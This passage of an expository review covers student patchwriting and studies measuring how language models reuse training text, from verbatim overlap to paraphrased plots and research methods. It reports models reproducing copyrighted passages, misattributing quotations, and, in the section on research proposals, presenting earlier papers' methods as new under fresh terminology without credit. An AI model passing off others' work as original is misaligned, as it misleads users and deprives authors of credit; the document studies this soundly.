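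Eight people are too few to show how common each view is, but other studies have found similar disagreement. Crocker and Shaw (2002), in *Research student and supervisor evaluation of intertextuality practices*, interviewed staff and postgraduates at a British university and found a wide range of attitudes, some contradictory. Martin surveyed 28 professors at a small Catholic college in the US about a student who closely paraphrases an encyclopedia and cites it. Every science professor who replied accepted this, as did 80% of the social scientists and 63% of those in the humanities.

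Schwabl and colleagues, working in Canada, found that instructors and students rejected patchwriting more often when it was described to them than when they read an example. Six of the eight instructors who answered said that making a few small changes to a source's wording was not acceptable paraphrasing. The same instructors then read a patchwritten passage that included ten consecutive words from its source, and only three rejected it. Four called it somewhat acceptable and one called it acceptable, although seven of the eight recognised that its style was too close to the original. Among students, 70% rejected the description and 35% rejected the passage.

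Part of that gap comes from the questionnaire. The instructors could answer yes, no or unsure about the description, but for the passage they could also choose "somewhat acceptable", and four of them, half the group, did. A yes-or-no choice would have forced those four to overstate their view.

### Why second-language students change words

Interviews help explain why so many students patchwrite while trying not to copy. For *Paraphrase or plagiarism* (2024), Roe, O'Sullivan and colleagues recruited five students from an English preparation course at the Singapore campus of an Australian university. The students had 15 minutes to read a research article about children's smartphone use and 30 minutes to write about whether children should have smartphones. The researchers then interviewed them about how they had used the article.

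Four of the five students thought of paraphrasing mainly as altering sentences. They swapped in synonyms, turned verbs into nouns and changed the active voice to the passive. One had turned "children" into "young age people". Another recalled that teachers in Korea would simply tell students to make a particular part passive or replace one word with another. Only the fifth student described working on the idea, which he said he had "simplified and elaborated" to support a point of his own.

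Fear also played a part. One student mostly quoted directly because that felt safe, but when the interviewer asked why copying was wrong, she said she didn't really know. Students who learn paraphrasing as a way to avoid accusations have good reason to change as many words as possible but no particular reason to rethink the passage, so they are likely to patchwrite by swapping in synonyms.

AI tools can now do this mechanical work in seconds. All five students worried that classmates were using technology to get an acceptable paraphrase with little effort, but few of the five thought the technology would help them learn. One said that students who use translation apps still don't know how to paraphrase. Five volunteers can't represent students generally, and they may have played down their own use of such tools because the researchers were from their university.

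### Whether teaching or AI feedback helps

Direct teaching seems to reduce copying. Roe and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both cite a 2010 study by Wette of 78 students in New Zealand writing in their second language. After eight hours of instruction, the students paraphrased and summarized more accurately and did less direct and near copying. Roe and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Perkins and colleagues, in which detected misconduct fell by 37% after an academic skills course.

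Neither result shows how much the teaching itself achieved. Wette's work was action research, in which teachers study their own classes, and students may improve over a term anyway. Detected misconduct includes more than patchwriting, and it can fall if students get better at hiding it.

There is less evidence on AI feedback. Ho (2024), in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Developing Paraphrasing Skills Among ESL Learners*, tested the chatbot as a tutor on paraphrases written by diploma students. It gave useful examples and instant feedback, but some of its explanations were wrong. Some of its improved versions were themselves patchwriting, so a student who accepted them would have mistaken patchwriting for good paraphrase. The study was small and examined only the quality of the chatbot's help. To learn whether such help reduces patchwriting, researchers would need to compare students who had it with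 similar students who did not, by having both groups paraphrase a new passage unaided.

### Word limits and artificial tasks

Teachers and researchers have suggested different limits on shared wording. Roig counted strings of five words, while an instructor in a 2012 study by Shi wanted quotation marks around anything longer than three. Both patchwritten versions of Marsh's sentence would pass Roig's test, since neither repeats more than four words in a row. The three-word limit would flag one of them for the ordinary phrase "bread at a loss". It would also flag anyone who named the enzyme in Roig's example, "mammalian histone lysine methyltransferase", which is four words long and has no synonym.

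A fixed limit also treats students unequally, catching more of those with difficult reading. The same five-word test flagged as many as 68% of students who paraphrased a hard paragraph, but no more than 19% of those who paraphrased an easier one. The limit can still be useful for picking out passages to check, provided that someone compares them with the source before deciding anything.

The experiments are much simpler than real writing. A student writing a real paper can quote a difficult passage, summarise it or leave it out, and those in the Citation Project quoted more often than they paraphrased. Roig's students had to paraphrase whatever he gave them, which probably raised the rate of copying. But he had warned them about plagiarism and they knew he would check, which probably lowered it. They also had no argument of their own to make, so the task couldn't test whether they would do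 something new with the source.

Judging tasks are artificial in a different way. Pecorari and Shaw's teachers saw only short extracts, without the rest of the dissertation or any knowledge of the student, and the red type may have drawn their attention to wording over ideas. But they also had the source, which a marker usually doesn't. Without it, a patchwritten passage with a citation may look like competent prose, and whether the student gets into trouble depends first on whether anybody thinks to check the source.

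## How much wording models reuse in ordinary answers

Unlike a student's paper, a chatbot's answer often comes with no sources to check it against. Researchers therefore search a very large collection of text for wording that also occurs in the answer, and measure how much they find.

### How researchers measure overlap

The method has five steps:

1. Build an index of the collection. It works like the index of a book, but it can locate any string of words, in some cases among trillions of them.
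2. For each position in the model's answer, find the longest run of text there that also occurs in the collection.
3. Discard runs below a minimum length, since every answer contains short phrases that somebody has written before.
4. Calculate the share of the answer that lies inside the remaining runs.
5. Do the same for texts that people wrote for the same task, because people repeat one another too.

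The measured amount of reuse depends heavily on the minimum length that counts as a match. A common minimum is 50 characters, the length of the first ten words of Marsh's sentence, "Supermarkets sell cheap bread at a loss to draw in". A method with this minimum would detect a model that wrote those ten words but miss the ordinary patchwritten version, which shares no run longer than 17 characters with Marsh's sentence.

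The measured amount of reuse also depends on which collection of text researchers search. The model's own training text would be ideal, but most developers don't publish it, so many studies search a large sample of the web instead. They can miss wording the model learned from text outside that sample.

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, used their RAVEN tests to compare the output of four early models, the largest of which was GPT-2, with the text the models were trained on. The models mostly reused short phrases from that text but combined them into new sentences. In models trained on Wikipedia, only 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, against 6% in human text of the same kind. Runs longer than six words were new more often in the models' output than in the human text. GPT-2 sometimes repeated a passage of more than 1,000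 words. The researchers suspected that models copy at such length when a passage occurs many times in training. The Wikipedia collection had 159 articles about the Boat Race in different years, and one 100-word run that three of the models reproduced occurred in it 56 times.

### Everyday requests to chatbots

The fullest study of ordinary use is by Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. "Non-adversarial" means that nobody was trying to make the model copy. The team put 3,696 prompts to 11 chatbot models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, covering 15 tasks of three types:

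- Creative: short stories, satire, fictional letters, and blog posts about travel and personal experience.
- Expository: simple explanations, tutorials, encyclopedia articles, and news stories about events from before and after the models' training.
- Argumentative: persuasive essays, film and book reviews, recommendation letters and statements of purpose.

They compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted exact matches of at least 50 characters, excluding anything the model could have copied from the prompt.

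On average, 7% to 15% of each model's text lay inside such runs. Google's Gemini 1.5 models had the least overlap and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the most. The team found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations between users and older chatbots, so the result doesn't depend on the team's choice of prompts.

Expository answers overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative ones. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27% overlap, while half of the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit forum had no matching run. Factual writing has more fixed phrases, which could account for some of the difference. But the models' news stories about events before the end of their training overlapped almost twice as much as those about later events. Both groups were news stories, so memorisation probably explains most of that gap.

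To measure how much human writing overlaps with the web, the study used stories and explanations from Reddit and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training had ended. The median human text of each type had no matching run, while the models' median share of text in matching runs was as high as 7.5%.

The film reviews were unusual because the average human overlap was above 7% even though the median was zero. Of the 135 reviews that matched existing text for at least 80% of their length, 101 were copies of older IMDb reviews and 21 were copies from other websites. Most reviewers had copied nothing, and a few had copied almost everything. The models' overlap was spread more thinly across many answers. A rule that classes text as either copied or original fits those reviewers quite well, but it is hard to apply to a model that repeats an occasional ten-word run in most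 of what it writes.

Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a run of 100 characters or more, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. In the most extreme cases, nearly the whole answer consisted of long passages found in several places online. Such an answer is not a synthesis, because the model adds nothing that the sources lack.

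The team also tried to reduce copying by instruction. They began conversations with either the standard instructions that Anthropic gave its Claude assistant or a request not to reproduce existing text. The standard instructions helped a little. The specific request cut the average overlap of Meta's Llama 3.1 models from about 16% to 6%, and that of the GPT and Claude models by at least three percentage points. Even so, models occasionally produced copied runs of 600 to 700 characters, or roughly 100 words. A user who asks for original wording will usually get more of it, but may still get a long copied passage.

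### How long a match has to be

Some of the 50-character runs were distinctive, such as one containing "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural", which occurs on only a handful of web pages. Others were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". The 7% to 15% figure counts both, so it overstates how much the models memorised.

Short matches can make a model seem to have memorised more than it has. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested how often an open model, OLMo 2 32B, continued Wikipedia passages word for word, using 5,000 passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. Over ten tokens (words or word pieces), the model matched 7.54% of the old passages and 1.84% of the new ones, which it could not have memorised. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good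 prediction. Over 50 tokens, it matched 0.74% of the old passages and 0.04% of the new ones, and the single new passage it matched turned out to contain older text.

According to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, researchers who study memorisation usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Aerni's threshold is about a quarter to a third as long, so the paper's case that the models memorised text rests mainly on the news stories and the comparison with people.

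Roig could treat five shared words as a sign of copying because his students had the paragraph in front of them. A five-word match means very little in a search of the whole web, where ordinary phrases turn up by chance. Cooper raises the same problem of chance matches with another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85-90% of a book after some further training. Its researchers counted any run of five words that occurred anywhere in the book, and searched about 100 times as much output as the book had text. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest runs, of hundreds of words, are genuine copies.

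Other tests on books have used longer matches. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers recovered significant amounts of some books from all four commercial models they tested. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised large parts of three books and effectively none of a fourth. They also found that a user could realistically extract much less than the model had memorised.

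### What a model can leak and what it tends to leak

Those book tests measure what a model can reproduce when somebody tries to extract text from it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) call this capability in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* They distinguish it from propensity, how much a model reproduces when nobody is trying to extract text. A model with high capability and low propensity has memorised a lot but seldom repeats it in ordinary use.

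The team compared the two in three models whose training text is public: Comma, trained on openly licensed English text; DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further on a mixture of Danish and English; and the larger OLMo 3 32B. All three are base models, which only continue a text and have not been trained to act as chatbots. The researchers gave each model five kinds of input, collected 10,000 outputs for each kind, and checked every output against the training text. They tested DFM Decoder separately on its Danish and English collections, which makes four comparisons in all.

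| What the model received | Outputs containing a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9% to 41.4% |
| One common word, such as "The" | 6.5% and 10.9% (DFM Decoder and Comma, English collection) |
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A sentence from an unseen source similar to the training text | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |

The last row measures capability, and the others measure propensity. To compare them, the team divides propensity by the sum of propensity and capability. A score of 0.5 means that the model copies as much unprompted as it does when pushed to copy, and a score near zero that it seldom copies unless pushed. With no input, OLMo 3 scores 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. For sentences, the scores were between 0.035 and 0.22.

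A model given no input is likely to reproduce text it has seen many times. OLMo 3's longest matches were mostly coding exercises and code. Comma's were about half licences and code, and DFM Decoder's Danish ones were formulaic notices from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century newspapers. Much of this is harmless. People are supposed to repeat a licence notice word for word, and nobody expects credit for writing it. However, repetition in the training text doesn't fully explain the copying. Comma also reproduced runs that occur only once in that text, in 6.6% of outputs with no input, compared with 5.1% when it was continuing a training document.

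The rows for sentences are closer to ordinary use, and they suggest that long copies are uncommon but not negligible. Each figure is for a single output. Across ten outputs per sentence, between 3.3% and 7.2% of everyday sentences led to a long match at least once. A service that answers millions of people would produce many such matches even at a low rate.

These results don't transfer directly to chatbots. The researchers warn that further training could raise or lower the rate, and that their sentences are not a sample of real requests. They did not test prompts that name a document's title or author without quoting it, which people often write.

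*Mimir* (2026) presents a small model, trained on text its developers had permission to use, and applies the same method to it. The paper reports that, even when the model was given openings from its training documents, its outputs had matches of 50 tokens or more with only 847 of about 141 million documents. But the whole audit used only 3,000 prompts, so the outputs could have matched only a tiny fraction of the collection. The share of outputs with a long match would be more informative.

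### From base model to chatbot

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. This post-training seems to move a model's wording away from existing text. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. They had both versions continue the openings of 500 human-written texts, then searched 3.5 terabytes of text, nearly all from before 2023, for matching wording. The table gives the share of words in the continuations that fall in matching runs of at least ten words.

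| Kind of text | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 37.5% | 23.7% |
| Fiction | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| News articles | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| College essays | 12.6% | 8.0% |
| Opinion pieces | 8.0% | 4.5% |

The human originals scored higher than either kind of model, at 55% for news and 67.6% for fiction. The searchable collection included the kinds of sources the originals came from, such as news archives and Reddit, so the search often found the human texts themselves. The higher scores therefore don't show that the journalists and storytellers were copying.

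That problem may also inflate the figures for base models. They received the opening of a real document, which may have been in their training text, so this resembled Barmina's capability test. The post-trained models received an instruction with the topic and a shorter opening, and Anand's team accepts that the difference in format may explain part of the gap. The direction of the change is still credible because it was the same for all five kinds of text, and another team found it with a different method.

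### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) set out to reduce copying with *ParaPO*, a method that trains a model to paraphrase memorised passages instead of reproducing them. They started with a million web documents and found the 16,000 passages that the model could continue most accurately from memory. They had a larger model restate each passage in different words, then trained the first model to be more likely to write the restatement and less likely to write the original.

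The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, and Tulu 3 8B, a post-trained model built from it. The first two rows of the table give the share of passages that a model largely reproduced when given the opening. The third gives the share of the model's creative writing that matched existing text in 11-grams. The last gives the share of well-known books and poems whose opening words the model could largely recall on request.

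| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Tulu 3 8B before | Tulu 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages reproduced | 33.4% | 21.6% | 19.9% | 15.7% |
| Book passages reproduced | 15.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 11-gram overlap in creative writing | 17.3% | 12.9% | 8.7% | 5.5% |
| Quotations recalled | 26.5% | 1.5% | 28.0% | 5.5% |

Post-training had already halved the 11-gram overlap, from 17.3% in Llama to 8.7% in Tulu, which supports Anand's finding. ParaPO reduced the overlap in both models. In a third model, an earlier stage of Tulu, the overlap fell from 16.8% to 12.3% according to the paper's text, but the paper's results for individual tasks imply a larger fall, to about 7%.

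Losing quotations is a serious drawback, because a model that can't quote accurately is worse at giving credit. Chen's team reduced the loss by training the model to follow instructions that allowed or forbade copying. One version recalled 27.5% of quotations when copying was allowed, almost as many as before, and had an 11-gram overlap of 6.3% when copying was forbidden. Without this training, instructing Tulu not to copy reduced its overlap only from 8.7% to 8.4%.

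A model may still be following its sources even if its 11-gram overlap falls. If it reproduced a memorised page but replaced every eleventh word with a synonym, no run of 11 words would match, and the page would score zero on Chen's measure. Yet 10 of every 11 words would still be the author's, in the same order, and Citation Project coders would call it patchwriting.

This outcome is plausible for two reasons. ParaPO's training examples are restatements of single short passages, the kind of writing from sentences that Howard and her colleagues blamed for patchwriting. ParaPO also did little to reduce the overlap in 5-grams, which fell from 97.4% to 97.0% in Tulu's stories and rose from 92.4% to 95.4% in its poems. Chen's team suspects that the model still starts to repeat a memorised passage but departs from it after a long stretch.

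The 5-gram figures don't show whether the model replaced copying with original writing or with close paraphrase. When nearly every word a model writes belongs to some 5-gram in the collection, a wholly original story would probably score almost as high as a disguised copy. To find out, somebody would have to match the trained model's output with the closest passages in the training text and sort the pairs into the Citation Project's categories. Chen's team did not do this, and they say that ParaPO doesn't directly target the reuse of events or characters in other words. ParaPO also doesn't make the model credit its sources, so even if it works perfectly, the model gives an uncredited paraphrase in place of an uncredited copy.

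### What counts of shared wording miss

Overlap counts can overstate or understate copying. They include stock phrases, book titles and correctly attributed quotations, which most readers wouldn't call copying. Aerni's team found models repeating statements from news interviews word for word, sometimes naming the right speaker and sometimes the wrong one or none. All of these repeated statements count equally as overlap, but only the correctly attributed ones give the speaker due credit.

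Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages and counted 1.42% as extractable when they required an exact match and 2.57% when they allowed a few altered tokens. Even the looser test would miss the version of Marsh's sentence that replaces almost every word with a synonym. Some researchers now compare meanings instead, as in *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), so that a paraphrase of existing text no longer counts as new.

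The results also apply to particular models, and most of those are now old or small.

| Study | Models | Text searched |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | GPT-2 and three smaller models | The models' training text |
| Aerni and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo; Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Llama 3.1 (three sizes); Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro | Web text up to March 2022 |
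| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Tulu 3 8B | The Pile, a public training collection |
| Barmina and colleagues | Comma, DFM Decoder, OLMo 3 32B | The models' training text |
| Anand and colleagues | Open models including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo 3 | Public text, mostly from before 2023 |

No one seems to have repeated Aerni's comparison on the leading chatbots of late 2026. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of style in research papers on language technology, includes a narrow check of some newer models. Its researchers gave models including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol the titles and abstracts of real papers and had them write the rest. They then compared each generated paper with its original and one unrelated paper, looking for shared runs of eight and 13 words. The models did not reproduce the original papers, although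 those from 2019 were probably in their training text. The little they shared included paper titles and a widely reported table of statistics. This is mildly reassuring, but the check could not have detected wording from anywhere else.

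## How models reuse sentences, plots and methods in new words

*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes an early case in which a model may have borrowed ideas without repeating their author's wording. Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They added Dennett's works to the collection searched by Turnitin, a text-matching program that many universities use, and ran the model's answers through it. Turnitin reported 5% similarity overall and matched no passage to Dennett. A separate search for shared strings found only stock phrases that analytic philosophers like. But a model trained to sound like Dennett probably takes more from him than phrases, and the article accepts that one could call its answers plagiarism of his ideas.

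Researchers have looked for this kind of reuse by comparing the meaning of outputs with that of training text, by planting known passages in the training text, and by asking experts to search for sources.

### Paraphrases and ideas in GPT-2

Lee, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, chose GPT-2 because a public reconstruction of its training text exists. They looked for three types of reuse:

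- Verbatim: the model repeats words or phrases exactly.
- Paraphrase: the model swaps in synonyms, reorders words, or makes the kind of changes that come from translating a sentence into another language and back.
- Idea: the model keeps the core content of a passage but condenses it into fewer sentences or spins it out into more.

Their paraphrase type is close to what writing teachers call patchwriting, and their idea type resembles an uncredited summary.

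For each output, a search engine picked the ten most similar training documents. A program then lined up similar passages, and further checks tested whether the sentences were paraphrases and mentioned the same names, dates and figures. On two sets of labelled examples, the program caught 87% to 99% of verbatim reuse and 72% to 79% of paraphrase. It caught only 30% to 41% of idea reuse, and when the team checked a sample by hand, only 62% of the passages it had flagged as idea reuse deserved the label, so the counts for ideas are rough.

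The team then fine-tuned GPT-2 by training it further on a smaller, specialised collection of text, and compared 10,000 outputs per setting with the original training text. The ranges in the table cover three methods of choosing each next word.

| Model | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.47% to 0.70% | 0.16% to 0.32% | 0.05% to 0.38% |
| Fine-tuned on patent claims | 0% | 0.36% to 1.71% | 0.21% to 1.61% |
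| Fine-tuned on COVID-19 research papers | 0% to 0.02% | 0.06% to 0.79% | 0.06% to 1.22% |
| Fine-tuned on abstracts of scientific papers | 0% | 0% to 0.02% | 0% to 0.01% |

Fine-tuning almost ended verbatim reuse of the original training text in all three models. Paraphrased reuse rose in the patent model and, with two of the three methods of choosing words, in the COVID-19 model, but nearly disappeared in the abstracts model. So fine-tuning can replace copying with paraphrase, but doesn't always. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning collections. The patent claims resembled GPT-2's original training text most closely, and leaving out the 30% of claims that resembled it most reduced the reuse.

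The COVID-19 model also paraphrased papers from its fine-tuning collection in up to 5.5% of its outputs, and copied them verbatim in at most 0.7%. In one case, it wrote that heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure raised the risk of severe COVID-19, and that heart disease raised the risk of death. A paper in the collection contained much the same statement, and the program counted the match as plagiarism.

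But this was a widely reported medical finding, and many of the 200,000 documents in the collection probably stated it, so nobody can tell whether the model took it from that paper. The clearer difference is that the paper cited five sources for the claim and the model cited none.

GPT-2 is also far smaller than today's chatbots, so these percentages are weak evidence of current rates of reuse. The study remains useful as evidence that verbatim and reworded reuse can change in opposite directions.

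### Plots and characters

Stories offer a clearer test than medical facts, because a novelist invents the plot. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *COPYBENCH*, tested whether models that had been asked for an original story would retell a copyrighted novel instead. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect summaries of 118 novels from CliffsNotes, a series of study guides written by people.
2. Have GPT-4 list about 20 important events from each summary, and list the characters' names.
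3. Give the model under test the opening of a story, based on one of those events, and ask it to write an original story from there.
4. Have another model check which of the listed events occur in the story, and have a program look for the characters' names, ignoring any that the opening already contained.
5. Count the story as copying events if it contains more than five of them, and as copying characters if it contains more than three.

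One story by Llama 3 70B shared three events and five characters with the first Harry Potter novel. It would count as copying characters but not events.

The team also tested near-verbatim reuse by giving each model 200 words from a novel and checking how closely it reproduced the next 50. In the table, "Instruct" marks a post-trained version.

| Model | Near-verbatim passages | Stories copying events | Stories copying characters |
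|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Larger models copied more of everything. Llama 3 8B hardly ever recited a passage, but about one in 22 of its stories reused more than three of a novel's characters, so a developer who tested only for recitation would have missed this copying.

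Post-training reduced near-verbatim copying in nearly every model but had mixed effects on the copying of plots. Llama 3 70B Instruct copied far less text, and far fewer events and characters, than its base model, though it also answered questions about the novels less accurately. After post-training, Mixtral copied less text nearly verbatim but copied events more often. Event copying also rose in a version of Llama 2 13B that other researchers had post-trained with public data, from about five of 1,770 stories (0.3%) to 27 (1.5%). GPT-4 did less near-verbatim copying than GPT-3.5 but copied events and characters more often.

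The most direct evidence comes from a filter that stops a model from completing any run of words found in the protected books. On Llama 3 70B, the filter cut near-verbatim copying from 10.5% to 0.6% but barely changed the copying of events (6.9% to 7.2%) or characters (15.6% to 15.5%). Instructing the same model to avoid copying existing works made little difference to any measure.

When people checked a sample of the automatic scoring, about a third of the events that the scoring model had marked as present were not in the story. Requiring more than five events gives some protection against single errors. The study did not include human storytellers for comparison, but Llama 2 7B is a rough substitute. Given the same openings, it passed the event threshold in only 0.2% of its stories, which suggests that a writer who merely continues the opening seldom reproduces the novel's plot by chance.

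CopyBench doesn't measure how often people receive borrowed plots in ordinary use. Each opening came from a famous novel, which encourages the model to continue that novel. But the scoring compared each story only with that novel, so a plot from any other book would have counted as original.

This kind of copying is also harder to predict than recitation. In *ISACL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict copying from a model's internal state after the model has read a prompt but before it writes anything. The classifier predicted near-verbatim copying with 92% to 95% accuracy, but the team had more trouble identifying copied events and characters.

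### Planting passages in the training text

If a model's story resembles a novel, it may have learned the plot from the novel, a study guide or thousands of fan websites. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty by training their own models. They inserted selected texts into the training text 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and left comparable texts out. They also deleted other documents that overlapped with the inserted ones. Because they chose at random which texts to insert and how often, any difference in how the models handle those texts must come from the insertion.

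In one test, the team took pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, drawn from news, Wikipedia and Quora questions. They inserted one sentence of each pair, chosen at random, into the training text and left out the other. They then checked which sentence the trained model gave the higher probability. A model with no memory of the wording would give the inserted sentence the higher probability about half the time. The models began to exceed that rate when the sentence had occurred as few as four times in a training text of at least 100 billion tokens.

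This shows that a model can learn a particular wording, not just the fact it expresses, after very little repetition. The test only compares probabilities, so it does not show that the model would write that sentence. Wikipedia passages showed the same gap in an 8-billion-parameter model, where four copies made a passage measurably more probable but the model began to continue such passages word for word only at 16 copies. Memorization also built up more slowly in models trained on 500 billion tokens, where the same number of copies made up a smaller share of the text.

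In another experiment, the team wrote short biographies of invented people, giving details such as birthplace, university and occupation. Some models were trained on exact copies of each biography, and others on versions that a language model had reworded. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded versions was better at inferring the details than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies that occurred many times. Varied wording apparently helped the model learn the content separately from any one phrasing.

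Published methods probably reach models in much the same way. Later papers summarise a method and blog posts explain it again, so a model may learn the method without learning anyone's sentences. This is an inference, since Wei and colleagues did not plant any methods or arguments. Models also don't always learn content from reworded text. When Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded exam questions, the models still couldn't answer the original questions.

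### Experts who searched for the source

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si and colleagues, 2024) reported that specialists rated model-written research proposals as more novel than human-written ones. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi suspected that the specialists had missed borrowed methods because nobody had asked them to look for any. They asked 13 experts in language technology to find the earlier work behind 50 model-written research documents.

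Of these, 36 were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using the system from the earlier study. The system searches for relevant papers, generates several hundred ideas on a topic, removes near-duplicates, expands the rest into proposals and compares them to find the best. It then searches for similar published papers and discards the proposals that are too close to one, about 1% of the total. The other 14 documents were examples that researchers had already published to show what such systems could do. Four came from Si and colleagues and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

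For each of 12 topics, an expert received five new proposals and scored three of them. Two experts reviewed the 14 published examples. The experts looked for papers available by April 2024, when Claude's training text ended, and scored each document from 1 to 5. The two researchers treated scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They emailed the earlier papers' authors about every such case and changed the scores based on the replies.

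| Score | Meaning | All 50 documents | Documents checked by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches that of one or two earlier papers point by point | 9 (18%) | 7 (14%) |
| 4 | Much of the method combines parts of two or three earlier papers | 9 (18%) | 5 (10%) |
| 3 | The method has a fair resemblance to earlier work, but not to any small set of papers | 16 (32%) | 4 (8%) |
| 2 | The method has a slight resemblance to earlier work and is mostly new | 14 (28%) | 2 (4%) |
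| 1 | The method is entirely new | 2 (4%) | 0 |

The source authors confirmed 12 documents, or 24%, as copied or heavily borrowed. Adding the six whose source authors did not respond gives 18, or 36%. None of the documents acknowledged its source.

The last column covers only documents that an expert had first scored 4 or 5. Six of the 18 ended up with a 2 or 3, so a third of the accusations that somebody checked did not hold up. If a third of the six unchecked accusations also failed, about 32% of the documents would count as plagiarised.

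The source authors confirmed copying in five of the 14 documents that researchers had published as showpieces (36%) and in seven of the 36 new proposals (19%).

One of the showcased proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", described a way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answers without looking inside the model. The expert found that each component matched one in *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. For example, the proposal's "resonance graph" described the same network as the paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items in a network is linked. Lin, Trivedi and Sun agreed that the proposal had copied their method. Reviewers in the earlier study had read the proposal without noticing the copying.

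This is patchwriting by synonym, as in one version of Marsh's sentence, but applied to a whole method. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. Simple prediction could produce the same result, though, because a model asked for a novel proposal will tend to use novel-sounding terms. We can't tell from the proposal alone which explanation is right.

### How far to trust the 24%

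The experts knew what the researchers hoped to find, because their instructions stated the study's hypothesis and recommended the attitude "I am suspicious of LLMs being able to generate novel research". Gupta and Pruthi admit that this could have led the experts to give higher scores. They rely on the source authors to correct the bias, and they publish every score and explanation so that readers can judge. The corrections evidently mattered, but source authors aren't neutral either, since a researcher who hears that a machine may have taken their method has some reason to agree.

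The researchers also acknowledge that letting the experts choose three proposals out of five is a limitation. An expert told to find plagiarism would naturally choose the proposals that looked familiar. If the 24 proposals that nobody scored were all original, the confirmed rate among the 60 new proposals would be 12% rather than 19%. The researchers still think their figures are probably too low overall, because busy experts will have missed some sources. Both arguments are reasonable, and the data aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

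The experts scored no human-written proposals, a more serious gap that the researchers do not list among their limits. Nobody knows how many early-stage proposals by doctoral students would match an uncited paper if an expert spent hours looking for one. People also lose track of whose idea they are using, as Dahlen's team found with students. The study therefore shows that these systems often present old methods as new, but not that they do so more often than people.

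The researchers compared the model's proposals with human work only by title. Across the 12 topics, the model's titles were about three-quarters as spread out as those of human papers. If a model explores fewer directions than researchers do, it is more likely to propose something a researcher has already done.

The study also can't show where the borrowed methods came from. The proposal system starts by searching for relevant papers, so Claude may have had the source, or a summary of it, in its context when it wrote. In that case the system should have been able to name the paper, unlike a model writing from training alone.

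### Whether software could have found the sources

The text-matching software Turnitin found none of the sources in the confirmed cases. OpenScholar, a research tool that searches 45 million open-access papers, suggested the right paper in only one case.

To test several ways of detecting plagiarism on a larger scale, Gupta and Pruthi asked GPT-4o to disguise 480 published papers as new research proposals. They used GPT-4o because Claude refused to plagiarise on request, although Claude had produced most of the confirmed cases without being asked to.

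| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees the proposal and its source together | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The model relies on memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| The model searches a database of papers, then compares | 51.3% | 68.5% |

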